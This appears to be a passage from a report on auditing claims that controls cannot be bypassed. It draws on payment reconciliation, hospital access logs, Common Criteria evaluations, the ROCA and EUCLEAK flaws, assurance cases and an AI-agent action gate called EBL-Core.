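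Reconciliation checks whether an approval exists, but the order of events can matter too. Process mining uses an event log to reconstruct how work was done. Each event in the log has a time, an activity and a case number, and the events of one case, such as one invoice, form a trace. Conformance checking compares each trace with a model of the permitted process.

One common method, which *Partial Order Resolution of Event Logs for Process Conformance Checking* (2020) describes, is to align the two sequences. The software pairs each recorded event with a step in the model and marks a skip wherever one has no counterpart. If the permitted order is invoice, approval, payment, three faulty traces could align as follows:

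| Recorded trace | Skips |
|---|---|
| Invoice, payment | The model's approval has no recorded event |
| Invoice, payment, approval | The model's approval has no event before the payment, and the recorded approval has no place after it |
| Invoice, approval, payment, payment | The second payment has no place in the model |

Steps that the software often skips show where people depart from the process.

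The software's findings depend on how the firm builds its cases. If every case starts with an invoice, the software never examines a payment without one, because that payment belongs to no case. If the payment records come from the firm's own system and not from the bank, they also omit any payment that bypassed that system. An approved invoice paid that way looks unpaid, and an unapproved payment does not appear.

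In *A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi (2014) applied process mining to purchasing data from a leading global bank. They found payments without approval and cases where one person had performed steps that the rules assign to different people. The bank's internal auditors had missed these anomalies when they examined the same data by conventional methods. Werner et al. similarly use automated procedures to search all recorded transactions for missing controls instead of testing each control by hand.

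In *Case Study*, Handler and Preslmayr (2023), auditors from the City of Vienna, describe an audit of all 2,550 of one organisation's purchasing cases from 2019. About 7% of the cases, or roughly 180, had an invoice recorded before the order, which suggested that employees had bought things without prior authorisation.

They also found that 17% of invoiced orders had never been released, the organisation's term for final approval. All of these orders were for office supplies, which did not need a release, so the higher figure does not indicate a worse problem than the 7%. A model of the permitted process therefore has to include its exemptions. An exemption can also hide a bypass if somebody classifies other purchases as office supplies, so a reviewer should check what is in the exempt group.

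Orders above €20,000 needed approval from two people, and all but one met this requirement. The exception had two recorded approvals, but one came from someone without authority to approve that amount, so a search for missing approvals would not have flagged it.

The organisation also required staff to check every invoice before payment, but they did not consistently record these checks, so Handler and Preslmayr could not tell whether the checks had taken place. The firm's ten payments without a recorded approval are ambiguous in the same way, because an approver may have agreed by email. Asking the approver will often settle the matter, but the firm should also look for the email.

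### Emergency access that became routine

A hospital can't let a missing permission keep a doctor from an unconscious patient's record. Most electronic record systems therefore let staff override the usual access rules, often by giving a reason, and the systems log each override. The override is a declared bypass path, so the question is whether staff use it only for its intended purpose.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions to its access controls. Staff used them so often and so widely that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff recorded were uninformative or came from a standard list.

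Later Norwegian figures show that staff still rarely used the emergency route. Hystad's 2014 master's thesis on access to patient records, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, cites a study by Røstad of eight hospitals. In one month, staff there used a general exception, intended for legitimate work that the access rules had not anticipated, for 17% of all record views. They used the emergency route 67 times. Hystad's own data show that staff at Sørlandet Hospital used exceptions 33,577 times in August and September 2013, and only 180 of these were emergencies. The most common reason was internal control or quality assurance, with 10,031 uses.

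Most of this may have been legitimate. Staff told Hystad that the standard permissions did not cover enough of their work, and that the list of reasons did not always include the real one. Hystad also cites an earlier project at another Norwegian hospital, where a third of the heaviest users did not choose their reason deliberately. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the recorded reasons to separate proper use from misuse.

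The measured rate of exception use can differ greatly depending on whether one counts views or patient records. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. The 17% figure is much lower, but it is a share of views, not records. If each view had an independent 17% chance of using an exception, a record viewed four times would have a 53% chance of at least one. A patient might care more about the share of records, whereas a manager deciding how many log entries to review needs the share of views.

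Hospitals have tried to make large logs manageable by looking for the reason behind each access. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a method that searches hospital data for an event, such as an appointment, that would explain why somebody opened a record. Investigators then examine only the unexplained accesses. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026), the method could explain over 94% of accesses. One University of Michigan system collected more than 4 million log records in a week, so if 6% were unexplained, investigators would still have about 240,000 to examine.

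A pilot at Oslo University Hospital searched for unusual patterns instead. Hystad reports that the software analysed about 7.3 million record look-ups and gave 150 of them an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to managers. Yet in two Norwegian surveys, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users said they had read confidential information without a professional reason. Hystad calls for research into why the software found so few cases. One possible reason is that it tested only eight of the 17 suspicious patterns the project had defined. Another is that looking up a neighbour on an ordinary working day may resemble normal work.

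Newer figures come from Australia, whose national system, My Health Record, lets patients restrict access with a code that clinicians can override in an emergency. PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* reports that monthly use of this override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and that only 8.2% of uses were for the intended purpose. In 2022 there were 6,557 uses, an average of 546 a month. However, Australia had meanwhile given everyone a record unless they opted out. With many more records, overrides could rise even if clinicians were no more willing to override the restrictions.

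The 2022 figure comes from *My Health Record Emergency Access*, a June 2024 report by the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator. The OAIC surveyed clinics and pharmacies that, according to the central log, had used the override at least once in 2022. Of the 222 that answered how often they had used it, 145 (65%) said they had not used it. Only 37 gave the right number. Some organisations kept their own register of each use, but all except one of these registers appeared incomplete.

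The regulator deliberately included some clinics and pharmacies with a high potential privacy risk, so the 65% is not an estimate for all those in Australia. But if the central log is right, all 145 organisations were wrong about their own use. Many had written policies, but almost half of those with a policy on recording each use admitted they did not keep the records.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

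Reconciliation can also produce false matches. For example, a supplier may send two invoices for the same amount, only one of which is approved. If the firm pays the unapproved one, the software may match that payment to the other invoice's approval and report no problem.

A second, independent search can show how often this happens. Suppose the firm also asks its budget holders to confirm each large payment charged to them. They identify 15 unapproved payments, including ten of the 20 that reconciliation found, so the firm now knows of 25. Since the budget holders caught half of the payments that reconciliation found, one can assume that they catch about half of all unapproved payments. Their 15 would then be half of the total, which makes the total 30:

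$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each search found, and $m$ is the number that both found. About five unapproved payments have escaped both searches. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture estimates a total, whereas Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next observation is new.

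The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the two searches had eight payments in common instead of ten, the estimate would have been 37 or 38. The firm also has to confirm that each finding is an unapproved payment, because false alarms raised by only one search would inflate the estimate.

Payments that both searches miss are a more serious problem. Suppose there are another 20 unapproved payments from a second bank account. Reconciliation doesn't cover that account's statement, and nobody charges its payments to a budget. The searches still find 20 and 15 payments, with ten in common, so the estimate is still 30, although the true total is now 50.

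The same error occurs in a milder form if some payments are easier for both searches to find. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the first and second searches find payment $i$. If the searches otherwise work independently, then for large numbers

$$\hat{N} \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \text{Cov}(p,q)}$$

where $N$ is the true total, $\bar{p}$ and $\bar{q}$ are the average chances, and the covariance is positive when the same payments tend to be easy for both. A positive covariance makes the estimate too low. In the example with two accounts, $\bar{p}$ is 0.4, $\bar{q}$ is 0.3 and the covariance is 0.08, so the formula gives 60% of 50, which is 30.

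If the searches tend to find different payments, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Two detection programs that read the same statement are more likely to find the same payments, which makes the estimate too low. The firm would do better to choose a second search that uses different data, such as asking suppliers what they received and into which account.

### Trends, unused paths and missing traces

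An unapproved payment on the bank statement proves that a bypass occurred, provided the firm has ruled out a missing record. Reconciliation found 16 problems among the 1,000 payments above €10,000, a rate of 1.6% that doesn't include the four split invoices it also found. The rate covers only payments on the statements the firm checked.

A firm that repeats the search each month can see whether bypass is growing, but chance could easily explain a small change, such as a rise from 20 unapproved payments in March to 26 in April. A change in the workflow can also affect the count temporarily. *As Transparent as Possible, System Implementation Governance Using Process Mining* (2024) found that violations in a newly introduced system first rose and then declined. The study excluded cases with unfulfilled requests, although these might also have been violations. Such exclusions can change the count,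 so a firm has to keep them the same every month to compare its results.

Matching effects to approvals cannot reveal a path that nobody has used, because an unused path produces no effects. If an old bank credential has been idle for three years, even perfect reconciliation over that period will not reveal it, and it may still work. The firm needs the bank's list of active credentials to find it.

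Some effects leave no independent trace. A payment appears in the bank's records, but reading a patient record doesn't change it. The hospital's main evidence that somebody read it is the access log, which the record system itself writes. Somebody who copies the underlying database files could read every record without adding an entry to that log, and no outside party keeps a record that the hospital could check the log against.

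## How reviewers judge a claim of non-bypass

Tests, proofs, network rules and bank statements each support part of a non-bypass claim, and a reviewer must decide whether together they are enough. For products such as smart cards and operating systems, the most developed procedure is the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation that came into use around 2000. The developer states what the product protects, an accredited laboratory checks that statement, and a national authority issues a certificate. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of all Common Criteria certificates, reports that an evaluation takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

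### What a Common Criteria evaluator checks

The developer has to write an architecture description demonstrating, among other things, that nobody can bypass the product's security functions. European certification bodies share guidance on how to do this for smart cards, the Joint Interpretation Library's *Security Architecture requirements (ADV_ARC) for smart cards, and similar devices* (2021). The description has to address three possibilities:

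1. An unexpected or undocumented path in the design might lead around a security function. Any such path counts as a flaw in the design or the implementation.
2. Another interface might offer a way around. The developer lists the other interfaces and explains why each has no contact with the security functions or offers no route past them.
3. A side channel might reveal a secret. This is a physical signal, such as power consumption or timing, from which an outsider can work out what the chip is doing. It counts as a bypass because it leaks information that the security functions are supposed to keep secret.

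The evaluator reads this description but also searches independently for vulnerabilities and decides whether an attacker of the expected ability could exploit them.

The developer has to argue for non-bypass because, according to the guidance, such properties "largely have no directly observable interface". An evaluator can test a PIN check by entering a wrong PIN, but no command can prove that a card has no other route to its signing key, so the evaluator has to examine the design. Version 2 of the standard listed non-bypassability among the functions a product could offer, but Version 3 made it a property of the architecture instead.

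Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) requires evaluators to check the argument for every available interface, which must either use the security function or be unrelated to it. In one example, a product's ordinary commands for opening, reading and writing files all protect them. The product also lets users create, delete and change batch jobs that have not yet run, so the evaluator must check that this facility applies the same protection. The firm's retry queue is much like a batch facility, and an evaluator who knew about it would ask whether a queued payment needs the same approval as a new one.

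The evaluator must fail the architecture description if it includes any component or interface that is missing from the other design documents. This rule would catch a retry worker that appears only in the architecture description, but not one that appears in no document. Under the methodology, evaluators working at the lowest level of scrutiny should expect low assurance that they have identified every relevant interface.

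Error messages can reveal some dependencies that a description omits. The methodology gives the example of an interface that can report a full disk, although nothing in its description explains why it would use the disk. Similarly, if the firm's payment service can return the message "supplier record not found", it probably reads the supplier file, even if the firm's description doesn't mention it.

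A developer guide from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) lists interfaces that developers tend to overlook. Some belong to the operating system or web server underneath the product. Others are maintenance and debugging interfaces that developers built for themselves and never disclosed, and IPA warns that secrecy may not protect these. The retry worker is similar to the latter, since an engineer wrote it to solve an internal problem.

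### The ROCA flaw

The best-known test of this procedure came in 2017, when *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, reported a flaw in a widely used library for security chips from the German chip maker Infineon. The flaw became known as ROCA. The library generated keys for RSA, a common method of signing and encryption. An RSA key has a public part and a private part, which should stay secret. The public part contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out those primes can calculate the private part. Infineon's library generated primes with far too little randomness, which made them much easier to find.

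Nemec and colleagues estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. In the worst case, breaking a 2048-bit key would take one processor core 100 years, but an attacker could split the work across a thousand cores and finish in about five weeks.

This was a bypass path that used none of the card's interfaces. Someone with the private key can sign a document without the card, its PIN or its owner. An evaluator could have confirmed that every command on the card checked the PIN and still missed the flaw. IPA's guide does list weak key generation among the things developers overlook.

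The affected library had passed several evaluations. A post on the cr.yp.to blog (2017) cites certificates from the German and French authorities and quotes a statement that the certification processes had found no mathematical weaknesses. The post concludes that Infineon's prime-generation method apparently never received public review. It also quotes the discoverers' complaint that certification "rewards" secrecy, because a product earns extra points if its implementation is hard for attackers to obtain.

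*ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post by the security company RSA, explains that a certificate covers only a defined "target of evaluation" and doesn't promise that a product is secure in every way. This is true, but it is a weak defence here because at least two of the chip certificates name the affected version of the library.

ROCA also exposed a problem with undeclared dependencies. In June 2017, a memo to all EU members named two affected products, but not the maker of the chip inside them. Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library, so the memo did not alert the Estonian government, which learned of the flaw in early September, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with those cards. Janovsky and colleagues later built software that linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that referred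 to those 16. Some of the 119 may be for unaffected products, since one certificate can mention another without the product containing the same part.

EUCLEAK, a second flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, became public in 2024. The time one calculation took depended on a secret number, which let an attacker with physical access to a device recover its signing key. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest level, even though evaluators must consider side channels. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified in Germany needed recertification because they met the criteria only with updated software.

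### Expert design review and standardised tests

In response to such failures, some specialists ask for more expert study of confidential designs, while others prefer standardised tests that anyone can repeat. The United States has largely moved its Common Criteria scheme towards standard profiles with prescribed tests, but European authorities have kept intensive design evaluation for smart cards.

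ROCA supports the case for testing in one respect, because an ordinary laptop can recognise an affected key in microseconds from its public part alone. Testers could have found the flaw without any design documents by collecting many keys and looking for patterns, provided that they thought of the right pattern. Svenda (2025), in *Lessons Learnt from blackbox analysis*, reports that examining devices from the outside typically revealed some weakness. However, Svenda, who helped discover ROCA, was describing research that aimed to find publishable attacks, so this success rate may not apply to certified products in general.

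Janovsky, Svenda and colleagues compared how strict products' certificates were with the flaws that later affected the products. For six of the nine requirements they examined, stricter certification correlated with less severe flaws, with coefficients between −0.24 and −0.35. The strongest correlation would account for only about 12% of the variation in severity rankings. Strictness correlated much more weakly with the number of flaws. The six requirements included independent testing and test coverage as well as the quality of the specification, so the result doesn't settle the dispute. The analysis also excludes smart cards, whose makers seldom report flaws to the public database the researchers used.

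They also question the laboratory's independence, because the developer pays it and so gives it a reason to be lenient. Confidentiality often prevents anyone else from repeating its work. They recommend automating at least some tests and publishing the results. They also cite a network camera whose certificate assumed that attackers could not connect a device to the local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface, which an attacker would be likely to try first.

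The payment firm can use both approaches. Anyone can repeat a test that tries to pay with every credential on the bank's list. But the test plan will not include a route that needs no credential unless somebody has studied how money can leave the account.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a certain property. Safety engineers use such cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. Suppose the firm has installed the payment gate described earlier. Its assurance case could divide the non-bypass claim into three smaller ones:

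1. The bank acts only on instructions that carry the gate's credential.
2. The gate sends a payment above €10,000 only if a matching approval exists.
3. Each approval records an authorised person's decision about that payment.

A developer can easily collect supporting evidence for each claim and never look for contrary evidence. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh proposed an alternative called eliminative argumentation. Under this approach, confidence grows as people identify specific defeaters and eliminate them. Goodenough and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

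| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the bank's credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The bank statement shows a payment sent with another credential |
| Undermining | The evidence | The bank produced its list before it issued a credential to another department |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | The list is correct, but a supplier can collect money by direct debit, which needs none of these credentials |

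The undercutting defeater is the easiest to miss because all the evidence is true. A reviewer could confirm every credential on the list and still miss the direct debit.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0. They want the smaller claims to imply the larger one, as in a logical proof, so that a gap such as the direct debit appears as a missing claim. They also require the justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. Developers record each defeater and how they resolved it, which helps reviewers and discourages developers from looking only for supporting evidence. If a doubt remains, such as whether a thief could take an approver's phone, somebody must consciously accept the risk and record the decision.

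Neither method guarantees a complete list of defeaters. Someone who has never thought of direct debits will leave them out of both the list of doubts and the path inventory. But people outside the project can add to a list of doubts, and the bank's account manager might think of direct debits immediately.

### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose a case depends on five smaller claims and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 77%. If they aren't, the chance could be anywhere between 75% and 95%. These figures don't account for any claim that is missing from the case.

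Goodenough and colleagues proposed counting defeaters, so that a case with nine of its ten known defeaters eliminated scores "9|10". The count is not a probability, and a developer can easily inflate it. Adding and eliminating 90 trivial defeaters would raise the score to 99|100 but leave the same doubt open.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They showed that the techniques could give implausible results, and found that proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment. Bloomfield and Rushby still see a use for probabilities, but only alongside a judgement that the argument is logically sound. They deny that one number can express confidence in a whole assurance case.

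A number makes most sense for parts of the case that involve frequencies, such as how often the gate wrongly releases a payment in tests. For the path inventory, the firm would do better to explain how it compiled the list and which doubts remain about its completeness.

### How well reviewers find flaws

A badly reviewed case can create false confidence. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and another company was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. One reason was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The payment firm's 600,000 successful payments a year could encourage the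 same assumption.

One disaster is not enough to estimate how often reviewers fail, and few controlled studies have tested people reviewing assurance cases. In a related experiment on code review, reported in 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more effective. A missing path may be even harder to notice, because a reviewer has no faulty line of code to look at.

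More reviewers help if they work independently. If each of three independent reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing a flaw, all three will miss it about 22% of the time. But if they all start from the firm's own description, they are likely to miss the same things, so the firm should ask at least one of them to start from the bank's records.

### EBL-Core as a scoped claim

EBL-Core, a specification that Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how to limit a claim to what its evidence supports. It governs the last step before an AI agent's action takes effect:

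1. A program checks one fully specified action, such as a transfer of an exact amount to an exact recipient, against the policies and the required evidence.
2. If the action passes, the system issues a grant, a single-use permit for that action.
3. Just before the action, the system checks that the grant is unused and that the action, policies, evidence and circumstances still match.
4. The system uses up the grant and carries out the action as one indivisible step, so nothing relevant can change between the check and the effect.

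A non-bypass claim for such a system has two parts. If $x$ is a protected action, they are

$$\text{ThroughGate}(x) \Rightarrow \text{ValidGrant}(x)$$

$$\text{Effect}(x) \Rightarrow \text{ThroughGate}(x)$$

The first part of the claim, that whatever goes through the gate has a valid grant, concerns the mechanism. Wu and colleagues argue for it from their rules, assuming among other things that nobody can forge a grant and that the system carries out exactly the action in the grant. The second part, that the effect cannot happen any other way, depends on the deployment. Wu and colleagues leave this part to whoever installs the system and state that they do not claim global non-bypassability.

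Their tests stay within the same limits. The program gave the specified result in all 34 fixed cases and all 15 checks of how grants change over time. In each of 100 trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. This is useful evidence against double payments at the gate but, like Khan's tests of his own gate, it doesn't show whether there are routes around the gate.

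Wu and colleagues list six things that a claim about a deployment must state:

- which effects it protects;
- which components can produce those effects;
- where the system checks grants;
- which components and keys it trusts;
- which alternative routes somebody has excluded;
- which failures remain outside the model.

Other researchers narrowed their claims only after something failed. Son withdrew a claim of complete mediation after a new test program found ungated paths, and Li and colleagues excluded every surface where they had recorded a violation. A narrow claim can still mislead if a buyer reads it as a broad one, or if it excludes the easiest way in, as with the network camera.

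### Questions for the payment firm

A reviewer of the payment workflow can work through six questions in order. The last column of the table shows what each question would have revealed about the workflow before the firm installed the gate.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What the reviewer would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Which effects does the claim cover? | A definition of the effect at the bank account, including split payments and the exact destination | The firm had defined a payment as a call to its payment service |
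| Which paths lead to them, and who listed the paths? | The bank's own list of users, credentials, standing orders and direct debits, compared with a search of the firm's code and network | The bank had two active credentials on its list, and the firm had declared one |
| What does the claim trust? | Each trusted component, the reason for trusting it, and any proof or analysis of it | The payment service was trusted, but it read the account number again after approval |
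| What did people try? | The number and type of tests, every failure, and every case removed from the results | The simulated bank never timed out, so no test used the retry worker |
| What would reveal a miss? | A comparison of the bank statement with the approvals, and proof that the comparison works | The firm checked only its approval log |
| Which changes void the claim? | The versions and dates covered, with a list of events that require a new review | Nobody had to report a new program or credential |

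The order matters because each answer sets the scope of the next. If the firm defines the effect wrongly, even a complete list of paths will cover the wrong ones. A strong answer to one question also cannot make up for a weak answer to another. If a credential is undeclared, the reviewer could reject the claim at the second question without looking at the tests, even if a million of them had passed.

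Asking who listed the paths is as important as asking for the list. The firm's engineers would probably describe the workflow as they designed it. The bank's list comes from the records it uses to decide whether to send money, which have to include every credential it accepts.

For the fourth question, the reviewer should look for tests that could have failed, such as the deployment checks described earlier, which include calling the bank directly with an old credential. The reviewer should choose some of the tests, because the firm may have fixed only the cases it knew about.

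The fifth question needs a separate test. Reconciliation might find no unapproved payments because there are none, or because the matching program is faulty. To find out which, two directors could use the emergency credential to send €10,001 to another of the firm's accounts without telling the staff who do the matching. If nobody reports the payment, months of clean results are much weaker evidence that there were no unapproved payments.

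### An overbroad claim and a defensible one

Before the review, the firm might have written this:

> No payment above €10,000 can leave the firm without human approval. The control has passed 100,000 tests, and nobody has ever bypassed it.

The first sentence covers every account and every way of paying, for all time, but the 100,000 tests used a simulated bank. The firm also has no basis for saying that nobody has ever bypassed the control, because it has looked only at its approval log.

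Suppose the firm now removes the retry worker and makes the bank cancel every credential except the gate's and the spare one in the safe. It also blocks direct debits and asks the bank to let online users view the account but not send money. It could then write:

> On 1 March, money could leave account A only through the payment gate or with the emergency credential in the safe. We base this on the bank's list of users, credentials, standing orders and direct debits for that day. The gate sends a payment above €10,000 only if an authorised person has approved that amount and that destination account. It treats payments on the same invoice as one payment. We trust the bank to enforce its list, and we assume that nobody has taken over the gate or an approver's phone. The claim does not cover our other accounts, or whether an approver made a good decision. On 2 March, we tried to pay with each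 cancelled credential, and the bank refused every attempt. Every morning we match the bank statement to the approvals. On 9 March, this check revealed a test payment that two directors had sent without warning. The claim lapses if the bank's list changes, if we install a new version of the gate, or on 1 June, whichever comes first. A payment above €10,000 without an earlier matching approval would disprove the claim, unless it was a recorded use of the emergency credential.

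This version of the claim is less impressive but more useful. An auditor can request the bank's list, repeat the refused payments and check whether the gate has changed since March. A customer who cares about another account can see that the claim does not cover it.

The claim could still be wrong. For example, the bank may accept telephone instructions from a director it recognises, and a list of users and credentials might not include that arrangement. A reviewer who thinks of this has a specific defeater, which the firm can resolve by asking the bank. If the bank does accept such calls, the firm can have the arrangement cancelled or add it to the claim as another exception.
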